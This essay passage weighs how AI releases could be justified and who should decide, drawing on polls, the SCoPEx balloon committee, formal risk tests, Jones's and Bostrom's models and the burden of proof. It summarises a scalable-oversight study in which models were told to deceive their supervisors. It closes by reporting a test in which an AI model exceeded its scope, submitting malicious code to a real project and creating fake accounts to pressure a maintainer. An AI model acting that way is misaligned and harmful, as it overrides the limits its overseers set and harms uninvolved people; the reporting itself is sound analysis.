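More than twice as many people wanted to wait in the institute's poll as wanted to stop in Quinnipiac's. The most likely explanation is the wording, since Quinnipiac offered "slow down" as an alternative and asked about powerful rather than superhuman AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In a longer analysis of its own survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated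 development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, so more than a third must have supported both. Someone who had to certify "strong public buy-in" could probably get either result by choosing which question to ask.

Opinion may also have changed less than it seems. In 2023, 49 percent of respondents to the AIMS survey thought AI development was too fast, compared with 64 percent in the AP-NORC poll. But 19 percent of the AIMS respondents were uncertain, and excluding them raises the 49 percent to about 60 percent.

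The support for independent standards is much harder to explain away. Quinnipiac also found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These answers are good evidence against leaving the decision to developers, but they don't show whether the public would have accepted Astra, because the questions weren't about a particular model. They also come only from Americans, who are about 4 percent of the world's people. Even a large majority in favour would leave a problem for anyone who starts from each person's rights, because if 80 percent of people accept a risk, the other 20 percent have to bear it too.

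### Harvard's balloon

Two Harvard scientists, Frank Keutsch and David Keith, faced the question of consent with a much smaller project, a solar geoengineering experiment called SCoPEx. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with particles high in the atmosphere. It might prevent many deaths from heat, but it might also disrupt rainfall in countries that had no part in the decision. Keutsch and Keith planned to release a few pounds of mineral dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and track how it behaved (Gelles, 2024, *This Scientist Has a Risky Plan to Cool Earth. There’s Growing Interest*).

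The scientists had no established body to ask for approval. Sikina Jinnah, an expert on environmental governance, told UC Santa Cruz that they had proposed the experiment in a "governance desert". So in 2019 Harvard created an advisory committee to review it, which Jinnah later co-chaired. Keutsch Group's *SCoPEx Governance* describes how the committee was chosen and funded. Three scientists from outside Harvard looked for a chair with no significant ties to the experiment and helped the chair find members, whom Harvard officials then appointed. The members worked unpaid, and Harvard's geoengineering programme offered up to $335,000 for the committee's activities.

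The committee could only advise. Harvard promised to respond to its first report before starting any field experiment. It also promised to change, delay or cancel the experiment if it concluded that going ahead as planned would endanger its goal of a lasting international research programme. Harvard based this test on what was good for the research and made no mention of whether the people under the balloon agreed to the experiment.

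The first flight was due in June 2021 near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. It would test the equipment and release nothing. The Keutsch Group pointed out that scientists and companies had flown an estimated 300 or more stratospheric balloons in 2019. It also promised not to fly without the committee's approval.

In February the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous organisations in four countries, and three Swedish environmental groups asked the committee to cancel the flight. In their letter, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021), they complained that the project had made an agreement to fly without talking to the Saami people or the Swedish authorities, and that Harvard had appointed the committee itself, almost entirely from people living in the United States. They refused to judge the balloon test separately from the technology it was meant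 to lead to, and they wanted that technology stopped until there was "full, global consensus".

The research team had already argued that no single project should have to settle whether geoengineering is ethical. SilverLining, a nonprofit that supports such research, took a similar position in *Comment on Proposed Governance Framework for Harvard University's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment*. It wanted a broader political process to deal with the effects on society, and it opposed direct public influence over small experiments. This is reasonable for a balloon that releases nothing, but the broader process didn't exist, so the objectors took their question to the only committee there was. An AI company could similarly say that one release adds little to the danger of the whole AI race, and its critics would have nowhere else to raise the larger question.

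On March 31 the committee recommended suspending test flights until it could make a final recommendation based on "robust and inclusive public engagement in Sweden", according to Legal Planet's *Solar Geoengineering and Public Engagement Trolling* (2021). The researchers accepted the recommendation. *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021) reports that the state-owned company due to launch the balloon announced the same day that it would not conduct the flight, so the committee was not solely responsible for stopping it.

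The public consultation never happened. A former chair of the committee writes in *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (Legal Planet, 2024) that the committee and the researchers had struggled over which of them should lead it. The team suspended its work in 2023, and Keutsch abandoned the experiment in March 2024. In *An Update on SCoPEx*, Harvard vice provosts Shaw and Stock called the committee's work "a valuable model" for future experiments. But Keith told Gelles that "if we do this again, we won't be open in the same way".

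A reviewer set up by the people it reviews can evidently tell them to wait. Critics still didn't trust this committee, even though its members were unpaid, because Harvard had chosen them and none of them came from Sweden. The committee also started late. Talati (2024), a co-chair, writes in *Brief Reflections on the SCoPEx Advisory Committee and Implications for Research Governance* that the researchers had already designed the experiment and that the university had planned the committee for a flight within the United States. Nobody had a duty to hold the consultation or a deadline for finishing it, so a temporary suspension lasted until the project ended.

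The elected council of Alameda, California, dealt with a similar problem much faster. In early 2024, researchers began spraying salt water from an old aircraft carrier to study how to brighten clouds. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* describes how the council learned about the experiment from the New York Times and voted unanimously in May to halt it. Unlike Harvard's committee, the council had the authority to make a final decision and answered to local voters. But it represented only one city, and the technology might eventually affect the whole world.

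### The cost of waiting

Keith thinks waiting is itself dangerous. He told Gelles that slowing global warming by one degree Celsius over the next century could prevent millions of heat deaths every decade. Supporters of fast AI development make a similar argument about medicine. If a model brought forward a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year, delaying it six months for a consultation would result in 50,000 deaths that the drug could have prevented. Many of the patients couldn't take part in the consultation, because they wouldn't yet know they were going to be ill.

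One reply is that endangering people is different from failing to rescue them. Hansson's right protects people against risks from what others do, and a company that waits hasn't given anyone cancer. That reply works for a company that chooses to wait, but less well for a government that forbids everyone to go ahead, because the ban keeps the drug from the patients. A dying woman might also gladly accept a risk that her healthy neighbour would refuse. Each of them can decide for herself about surgery, but a model's release exposes them both, so one of them will be overruled whether or not the model is released.

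People who aren't yet alive have no vote either, and a disaster could kill them or prevent their births. The philosopher Mathias Risse (2023), in *On the Role of Solar Geoengineering in Combatting Climate Change*, suggests that listening to Indigenous people is partly a way to address the fact that only the living can join such debates. So the fact that future patients can't vote doesn't settle the matter in favour of going ahead.

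Neither a country's public nor its regulators can bind developers in another country. The American start-up Make Sunsets began releasing sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico in 2022. When the Mexican government said it would ban this, the company moved to Nevada and California, and Poulin reports that it was still launching balloons in February 2026. President Trump raises the same difficulty about AI, warning that China will gain an advantage if the United States slows down. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 respondents thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half thought the same about competing with China, but they didn't have to choose between the two.

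A treaty could solve this problem if every government able to build frontier models joined it. But requiring all of them to join would give each a veto over the restrictions, and a government that expected to win the race would have a strong reason to use its veto.

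## Which test a justification should pass

Even if every government joined a treaty, they would still have to agree on what makes a training run or release justified. People arguing about who should decide often disagree about this without saying so. In June, Anthropic pointed out that weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, so the bypass added little danger. Officials cared about what an attacker could do with Mythos-level abilities, regardless of what other models could do. Even a neutral judge with all the evidence would have had to choose between these two standards, and the choice could have decided the case.

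### Four tests and one release

Most arguments about justification rely on one of four tests.

1. Under a ceiling, the chance p that the model leads to a catastrophe must stay within a fixed limit L, however large the benefits: p ≤ L.
2. Under a net benefit test, the expected benefits must be greater than the expected harm: E(B) > E(H).
3. Under a marginal risk test, the decision must add little to the danger that would exist anyway. If P is the chance of a catastrophe from any source, then P(with the release) − P(without it) ≤ m, where m is a small number.
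4. Under a no-alternative test, there must be no less risky way to get about the same benefit.

Suppose a company wants to offer a new medical model to the public, and everyone accepts the same estimates for its first year. Doctors using the model would save 200 lives. There is a 5-in-10,000 chance that someone would use it to make a biological weapon and kill 10,000 people, which comes to 5 expected deaths. In nine out of ten such cases, the attacker would otherwise have succeeded with a rival's model, so the release raises the overall chance of an attack by only 0.5 in 10,000. If the company gave the model only to hospitals, doctors would still save 198 lives, and the chance of an attack would fall to 0.2 in 10,000.

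| Test | Public release | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 | Fails |
| Net benefit | 200 lives saved, 5 expected deaths | Passes |
| Marginal risk of at most 1 in 10,000 | Adds 0.5 in 10,000 | Passes |
| No less risky alternative | Hospitals alone would get almost all the benefit | Fails |

Two of the tests favour the public release and two don't, even though nobody in this example disputes the facts. The hospital-only version would pass all four. An economist who compared every option would also choose it, because it saves 197.8 lives after subtracting expected deaths, compared with 195 for the public release. But a net benefit test often compares a release only with no release.

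### Limits of tolerable risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks at work, has published ceilings on risk for decades. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish them, and it produced its first account of tolerable nuclear risks in February 1988. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach to other industries.

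HSE sorts risks into three bands. A yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable in almost all circumstances. A yearly chance below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable, so the middle band works much like a no-alternative test. HSE also regards the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if such an accident would occur more than once in 5,000 years. California's SB 53 uses a similar number of deaths to define a catastrophe but sets no limit on how likely one may be.

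Regulators convert limits like these into quantities they can measure. Data published in 1977 suggested that a radiation dose of 50 millisieverts in one year would give about one worker in 1,600 a fatal cancer. That risk was below the limit of 1 in 1,000, so British regulations adopted 50 millisieverts as the maximum in 1985, according to King's College London's *Concepts of Risk*. Scientists later reappraised the evidence, and the maximum is now 20 millisieverts.

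AI has no equivalent of the millisievert. Companies mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds leave out how likely the harm is, which also depends on who wants to cause it and what obstacles they face. They contrast this with American aviation, where a failure that prevents safe flight and landing must not happen more than once in a billion flight-hours. The Federal Aviation Administration sets that limit, and manufacturers have to meet it.

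Some researchers propose choosing a limit on risk first and working back to a capability threshold. For example, if the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a successful biological attack each year, and 100 people a year attempt one, each may have at most a one-in-a-million chance of success. If their chance without AI is one in 10 million, a model that makes success more than ten times as likely breaks the limit. The company could test for that increase with volunteers working on harmless substitute tasks. It would still be guessing at the number of attackers, so it should set its threshold well below a tenfold increase. The EU's code of practice calls for such a safety margin, and Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out.

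A ceiling doesn't account for a model's benefits. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes scoring each use of an AI system on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and ease of auditing, and approving the use only if every score reaches a set threshold. None of the five scores measures benefit, so a model that finds cancer drugs gets no more leeway than one that writes advertisements.

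A limit on each model's risk also doesn't limit the total risk. Fifty models that each carry a 1-in-10,000 risk together carry a risk of about 1 in 200. HSE's limits for individuals don't fit extinction well either. A 1-in-10,000 chance that everyone dies exposes each person to no more risk than HSE might tolerate near a factory, but it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. The limit on extinction risk from AI should therefore be far lower.

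### Jones: growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies the net benefit test to AI as a whole. He assumes that using AI makes consumption grow at a rate g each year but also carries a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as

v(c) ≤ g / δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. Americans consume about $40,000 each, and economists put a year of life at around $250,000, so v is about 6 today. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, g / δ is 10, and the gamble is worth taking. But as people get richer, another dollar means less to them and staying alive means more. They should stop once v reaches 10.

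How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People would then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit. People would stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, having accepted a 4 percent risk. With a yearly risk of 2 percent, g / δ is only 5, and they shouldn't start. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

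In a second version, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt AI. The table gives the largest chance of extinction they should accept.

| What AI provides if it goes well | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 percent growth, and lives of 200 years instead of 100 | 57.2% | 29% | 26.5% |

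If γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth barely raises the acceptable risk. Longer lives raise it greatly, because they add years of life, which are also what extinction would take away. A forum using this test would therefore have to decide, with almost no evidence, whether AI will double human lifespans.

Jones leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden added this option in *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), then announced in 2025 that a coding error had hidden some cases in which a pause was best.

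### Bostrom: how long to wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches much higher figures than Jones. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because everyone alive today will otherwise die anyway. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it with a chance x of killing everyone would lengthen the average life if

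(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. Nearly all of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If success gave people 60 years instead, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait for safety research. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a fifth each year. Under his basic formula, the best launch date is a little over seven years away, when the risk has fallen to just under 10 percent. After that, another year of research would reduce the risk by less than the chance of dying during that year. If the risk started at 5 percent, it would be best to launch at once. In more detailed versions, it is often best to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for some months or a few years while researchers study it.

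These results also depend on a moral assumption, because Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He wrote in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile for someone who also counts future generations, because extinction would prevent all their lives while a delay would only postpone them. Similarly, in Jones's equations, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI doesn't lengthen lives.

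An average also doesn't show who gains and who dies. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the share of the population that dies. By the same arithmetic, killing 97 percent of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years each would raise the average from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would call that justified. Bostrom doesn't claim that his calculations support a particular policy, and in the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he says that a full judgment would have to consider other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström still reads him as mostly favouring haste, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

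Neither Jones nor Bostrom evaluates a single release. A company that releases a slightly better model can take credit only for bringing 1,400-year lives closer. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day from all causes. If a release brought a cure for all of these causes forward by one day, a simple count of lives would justify about a 1-in-47,000 chance of killing everyone. The company would have to show that the release brought the cure forward by a day and that its risk was no higher than that.

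### If others would build it anyway

If a rival already sells a model with the same dangerous abilities, withholding another one protects nobody, because attackers can use the rival's. Patients also lose the extra benefit the withheld model would have brought them. The danger may even increase if the most careful company holds back and its customers move to the others. It seems odd to forbid a release that leaves everyone at least as safe as before. Ziosi and colleagues point to a similar principle in European transport, where a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing ones.

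A company that argues this way has to count benefits the same way. If the rival's model would have saved 190 of the 200 lives in the medical example, the company can claim credit for only 10.

The marginal risk test has a more serious problem when several developers rely on it at once. Suppose the world faces a 5 percent chance of catastrophe if at least one of five developers releases a certain kind of model, and no such chance if none does. If the other four release, the fifth adds no risk. The same is true of each developer, so all five pass the test, even though together they account for the whole 5 percent.

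One company has to release first, though, and its release adds all 5 points. A forum could therefore count only models that are already available. But the first company will say that a rival is a month behind, so its own release only brings the danger forward by a month. All five companies can make this argument about each other, and their predictions may come true only because each company acts on them.

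Companies also rarely know what their rivals will do. If each of the other four has an independent 50 percent chance of releasing, there is a 1-in-16 chance that none does, and the fifth company's release adds about 0.3 percentage points of risk. If each has a 90 percent chance, the fifth release adds 0.0005 percentage points. A company can therefore make its estimate of its own marginal risk hundreds of times smaller by being more pessimistic about its competitors.

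Another solution is to divide the responsibility. Economists can do this by averaging what each company adds over every order in which the five might release. Each is first in a fifth of the orders, so each is responsible for 1 point, and the shares add up to 5. With fifty developers, however, each share would be 0.1 points, so all fifty might pass the test while the world still faced the 5 percent risk.

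The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference alone. When five soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, each can say that the prisoner would have died anyway, but nobody concludes that they did nothing wrong. A developer acting alone can fairly answer that a soldier who refuses to fire doesn't save the prisoner. A government with authority over all the developers can't give that answer, because it can choose between a 5 percent risk and none. A regulator that judged each release by its marginal risk would lose the main advantage of overseeing every developer.

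The example also assumes that one release creates the whole danger. That is realistic for a weapon recipe or for weights that anyone can download, but not for accidents. If each company's training run has an independent 1 percent chance of getting out of control, the fifth run adds almost a full percentage point to the total risk even if the other four go ahead. "Others would build it anyway" is therefore a much better argument about misuse than about loss of control.

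Companies use the argument in their frameworks in several ways. Meta's 2025 framework reserved its strictest response for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so that response wouldn't apply if another company's model enabled the same scenario. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that this wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and to announce the change publicly. Anthropic also allows the argument, but requires the extra approvals already described.

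According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies also measure marginal risk against different baselines, including human performance, rivals' models and their own previous model. They warn that a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in danger. If companies allow each release to be 10 percent more dangerous than the one before, the danger can more than double in eight releases that all pass the test. A baseline fixed at a particular date would prevent this.

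### Radiation law: justify first, then make it safe

Radiation protection has the closest legal precedent. In the UK, nobody may introduce a new type of activity involving ionising radiation until the government has found it justified. *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* set a net benefit test, in which the government weighs the activity's economic, social and other benefits against the harm it might do to people's health. Regulators then require operators to keep doses as low as they reasonably can and within strict limits for each person. An activity that stays within the dose limits can still be unlawful if its benefits don't outweigh the harm to health.

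The most recent reactor decision concerns a small modular reactor designed by Rolls-Royce SMR. The Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, applied for the decision in July 2024. On March 13, 2026, Emma Reynolds, the environment secretary, found the reactor justified, with advice from eight public bodies, including the nuclear and health regulators (UK Government, *Nuclear justification approved for Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactor*, 2026).

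In the UK Government's *The Secretary of State’s decision as Justifying Authority on the Regulatory Justification*, the minister weighs the main benefits of a nuclear reactor, which are low-carbon electricity, a reliable supply and jobs, against radiation, waste, environmental damage and the possibility of an accident. People living near a reactor should receive at most 0.3 millisieverts a year from it, compared with an average of 2.6 from all sources, most of them natural. A large accident could cost tens of billions of pounds, but the minister considered one very unlikely.

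She didn't reduce these to a single sum. The decision document gives no probability for a large accident and says that nobody can yet determine the precise cost of the electricity. She relied on other regulators to control many of the dangers later. She also didn't have to show that Britain lacked a less risky source of power. That would have required a much longer comparison with wind and solar, because the document puts nuclear power's lifetime emissions at about the level of renewables.

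The government's public consultation lasted eight weeks and drew 50 responses, 40 of them from individuals. The government asked whether the reactor was a new type, whether the definition was suitable and whether the application contained enough information, but not whether the reactor was justified. It had said it expected to consult again on the proposed decision, but decided not to because it thought the evidence was clear. The government also had an interest in the result, because it had awarded a grant of up to £210 million towards the design and a state-owned company had already picked the reactor for Britain's first small modular plants.

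Parliament still had to approve the decision. Westminster Brief's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026) records that three speakers made four contributions when a House of Lords committee debated it on July 7. The regulations became law later that month, two years after the application. Any reactor still needs a site licence, planning consent and environmental permits.

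Even this fairly lenient procedure may be scaled back. A government-commissioned review recommended treating standard water-cooled reactors as justified without a separate decision for each design. Truman reports in *Rolls‑Royce SMR receives positive justification decision* that the government agreed with the aim and plans a single application covering all such reactors.

The British minister judges a type of activity, and every later reactor of that type can rely on her decision. A government could likewise decide whether it is ever justified to offer the public AI models that can break into well-protected systems unaided. Each new model in that class would then need only a safety review. Two years would be far too long to decide on each model separately, since its successor would be out before the decision. The approval would need an expiry date, because AI models of one class keep gaining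 abilities, while reactors of one design stay much the same for decades. It would also need competent regulators to control the dangers afterwards, which the British minister could take for granted.

### No less risky way

Radiation law only partly covers the fourth test, but the EU's Habitats Directive, which protects important wildlife sites, states it directly. Authorities may approve a project that would damage a protected site only if there are no alternatives, the project serves an overriding public interest, and the government compensates for the damage. A road through a marsh can fail this test because a slightly longer route would avoid the marsh, even if the road's benefits far outweigh the harm to the birds.

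For AI, the alternatives might be a two-month delay, a smaller model, or access for vetted users only. A reviewer can often tell that one of these is safer without knowing how dangerous either option is or putting a value on the future of humanity. That makes the test far easier to apply than Jones's or Bostrom's. As with the whaling court's test, a company can still get around it by choosing a convenient aim, such as launching before a rival. The reviewer therefore has to count only what the public gains from the release. Because even the least dangerous option may be too dangerous, the test also needs a separate limit on acceptable risk.

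Current AI rules require much less than radiation law does. The state laws don't require companies to weigh benefits against risks, and the EU's code in effect lets each company set its own limit on risk. Anthropic's policy comes closer to a net benefit test. None of these clearly requires a company to show that a narrower or later release would have been worse.

Ziosi and colleagues note that companies in other safety-critical fields often have to show that they couldn't reasonably have reduced the risk any further before release. Meeting such a requirement would take AI companies little extra work, because they already choose between kinds of access. OpenAI must have had reasons for limiting only Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers instead of, for example, keeping the whole model with that group for another month. A no-alternative test like this would require OpenAI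 to publish those reasons.

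## How much proof to demand, and from whom

To show that it had no safer way to release a model, a company needs evidence of how risky each way is. In the medical example, everyone accepted the same figures. In a real dispute, the company might put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and its critics at 1 in 100, and the forum might find neither figure convincing. The forum still has to allow or forbid the release, and the burden of proof determines which.

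Suppose the forum requires 99 percent certainty from whichever side has the burden of proof. If the developer has it, the forum forbids any model with more than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If the critics have it, the forum forbids only models that are at least 99 percent likely to be dangerous. Between those thresholds, the outcome depends on who has the burden, and most cases fall there when evidence is limited. If the standard were "more likely than not", the burden would matter only in an exact tie.

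### What each mistake costs

A forum can work out its standard from the costs of its mistakes. If it refuses a harmless model, the public loses the model's benefits, B. If it approves a harmful one, the public suffers a loss, L. When the probability of harm is p, approving has an expected cost of p × L and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. The forum should approve only if

p × L < (1 − p) × B

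which is the same as

p < B / (B + L)

If B is 1 and L is 999, the limit is 1 in 1,000, so the forum needs to be more than 99.9 percent sure that the model is harmless. If both mistakes are equally bad, the limit is one half, which is roughly the standard in civil courts.

Hospitals and criminal courts already adjust their standards of proof according to which mistake would be worse. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price quotes his colleague Heather Douglas on how they differ. Emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack is far worse. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

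For AI that might threaten humanity, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on risk of about 1 in 10 million, the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. In the formula, this means that wrongly approving such a system is about 10 million times as bad as wrongly refusing it. Price leaves out a detail that greatly affects how strict the limit is, which is whether it applies to each model, each year or AI as a whole.

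Most refusals would also be temporary. If the loss from a month's delay is only 0.1 instead of 1, and the developer can use the month to remove the danger, the limit falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. A forum can therefore demand much more proof to let a company skip a short delay than to ban a model for good.

### The case for putting the burden on developers

A developer chooses to impose the risk, profits from it and holds most of the evidence. If critics had to prove that a model was dangerous, the developer would have a reason to test it as little as possible, because any test might give them evidence. A developer who has to prove safety must look for problems. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, but they could hardly avoid doing so if approval depended on it.

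Price recounts the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, warned that the weather was too cold to launch. Their managers at first recommended a delay. A NASA official replied that he was "appalled", and the managers overruled the engineers. In effect, the people who wanted to stop the launch had to prove their case overnight.

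NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on a shuttle flight, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that the agency's engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in disaster, so the engineers were much closer.

### The case for putting it on those who would stop them

People are usually free to act unless someone gives a good reason to stop them. Developers can never prove that a model won't do something terrible, because they can't test every situation. A forum that demanded such proof could ban every frontier model without saying so. Officials may already lean towards refusal, since the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed, while nobody can identify the patients a forbidden model would have saved. In the United States, free speech law might put the burden of proof on the government, as it does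 for film censors.

Price considers the objection that anyone could stop a project by inventing a big enough disaster, which is much like the German judges' worry in the collider case. He calls the objection reasonable and answers that a forum has to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern. He adds that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer about AI as a whole, but the risk from a particular release may well be tiny.

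Courts often deal with this problem by dividing the burden of proof. One side must first produce enough evidence to deserve an answer, and the other must then persuade the court. SB 53 divides it this way for whistleblowers, and the German judges wanted a coherent account of the danger before the state had to respond. For a frontier model, critics would describe a specific way it could cause a catastrophe and give some evidence for each step. The developer would then have to show that the risk was below the limit.

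Amazon's report on Fable 5 would probably have met the first requirement, but a general complaint that AI is moving too fast wouldn't. Dividing the burden of proof seems fairest, because it protects developers from having to rebut invented disasters and still makes the people with the evidence produce it.

### When the argument is wrong

Suppose the developer responds with a careful argument that the risk is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why the forum shouldn't simply accept that figure. It is the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is sound, and the argument may contain a mistake. If X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound and ¬A means that it is flawed, then

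P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The first part of the sum is still about one in a billion. The second is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the developer's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

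A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. People can also misapply a theory, or the theory itself can be wrong, and for AI the theory is the weakest part.

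One objection is that a mistake could just as easily have made the estimate too high. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any correction will raise it. Another objection is that no argument will ever be good enough, since every argument might be flawed. They reply that a second, independent argument helps a lot. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion.

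The chance that a company's safety argument is flawed affects what a forum should ask for. Suppose a company puts the risk of a release at 1 in 100,000, a hundred times below a limit of 1 in 1,000. If there is a 10 percent chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk is 2 percent if it is, the total risk is about 1 in 500, which exceeds the limit. Lowering the company's estimate to one in a billion would barely change that total. To meet the limit, the company would have to cut the chance of a flaw by about half, for example by having a separate team check the argument from scratch. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability below 10^-40, yet *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of such probabilities.

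### Igniting the atmosphere

Before testing the first atomic bomb, scientists on the Manhattan Project had to judge a risk to the whole world. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could set off nuclear reactions in the air's nitrogen that would spread through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he did some calculations and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Others at Los Alamos did more detailed work before the first test, Trinity, on July 16, 1945.

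Three Manhattan Project scientists set out the case against a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere in 1946, the year after the Trinity test. Their main argument was that very hot air loses energy as radiation faster than nuclear reactions can replace it, so the reactions die out. They concluded that no self-sustaining chain of reactions was "likely to be started", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Where they were unsure of the physics, they assumed the worst. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

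The famous figure of about three in a million appeared in a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She wrote that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth were higher than that, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was "simply impossible", and that Buck had misunderstood Compton. He also told Horgan that Compton hadn't seen the calculations. Later writers give differing versions of Buck's figure.

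| Where the figure appears | Chance of destroying the Earth |
|---|---|
| Buck's 1959 article, quoted by Inside Science | Slightly less than 3 in 1 million |
| Horgan's summary of Buck's article | Slightly less than 1 in 3 million |
| The historian James Hershberg, in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* | 3 in 10 million |
| *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) | Less than 3 in 100,000 |

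The highest figure is a hundred times the lowest, so the story is poor evidence of how anyone decided to go ahead. If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, it was not very strict. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so it allowed for about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Buck quotes him as saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take the chance. But Germany surrendered two months before the test, so by then waiting was less dangerous and the limit should have been stricter.

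Bethe was right about the atmosphere, but in the formula his "impossible" only means that the risk is zero if the physics is correct. Los Alamos scientists did make serious mistakes about nuclear reactions. In 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would barely react.

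*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* revived the story for AI by naming the probability that powerful AI escapes human control the "Compton constant". The paper tried to learn something about that probability from games in which AI systems supervise stronger ones, and rated the systems much as chess players are rated. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent would score about 10 points out of 11. When the supervised system was stronger by that much, the estimated success rate of supervision ranged from 9.4 percent in a war game to 51.7 percent in a debate, where a judge who picked the winner at random would be right half the time.

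The researchers admit that these games are much simpler than real supervision. They also instructed the models to deceive, so the games don't show how often a model would deceive without being told to. Bethe could calculate how quickly hot air loses energy, but AI researchers have no comparable equation for a model, so nobody can calculate the Compton constant yet.

### What tests can support

Developers and outside evaluators can measure how a model behaves in tests, but even if the tests are realistic, they need a great many to show that failures are rare. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A developer therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that the model fails less than once in 1,000 times, and about 3 million to support a claim that it fails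 less than once in a million.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that no real-world harm resulted. Even 43 runs without a failure would have ruled out only failure rates above about 7 percent.

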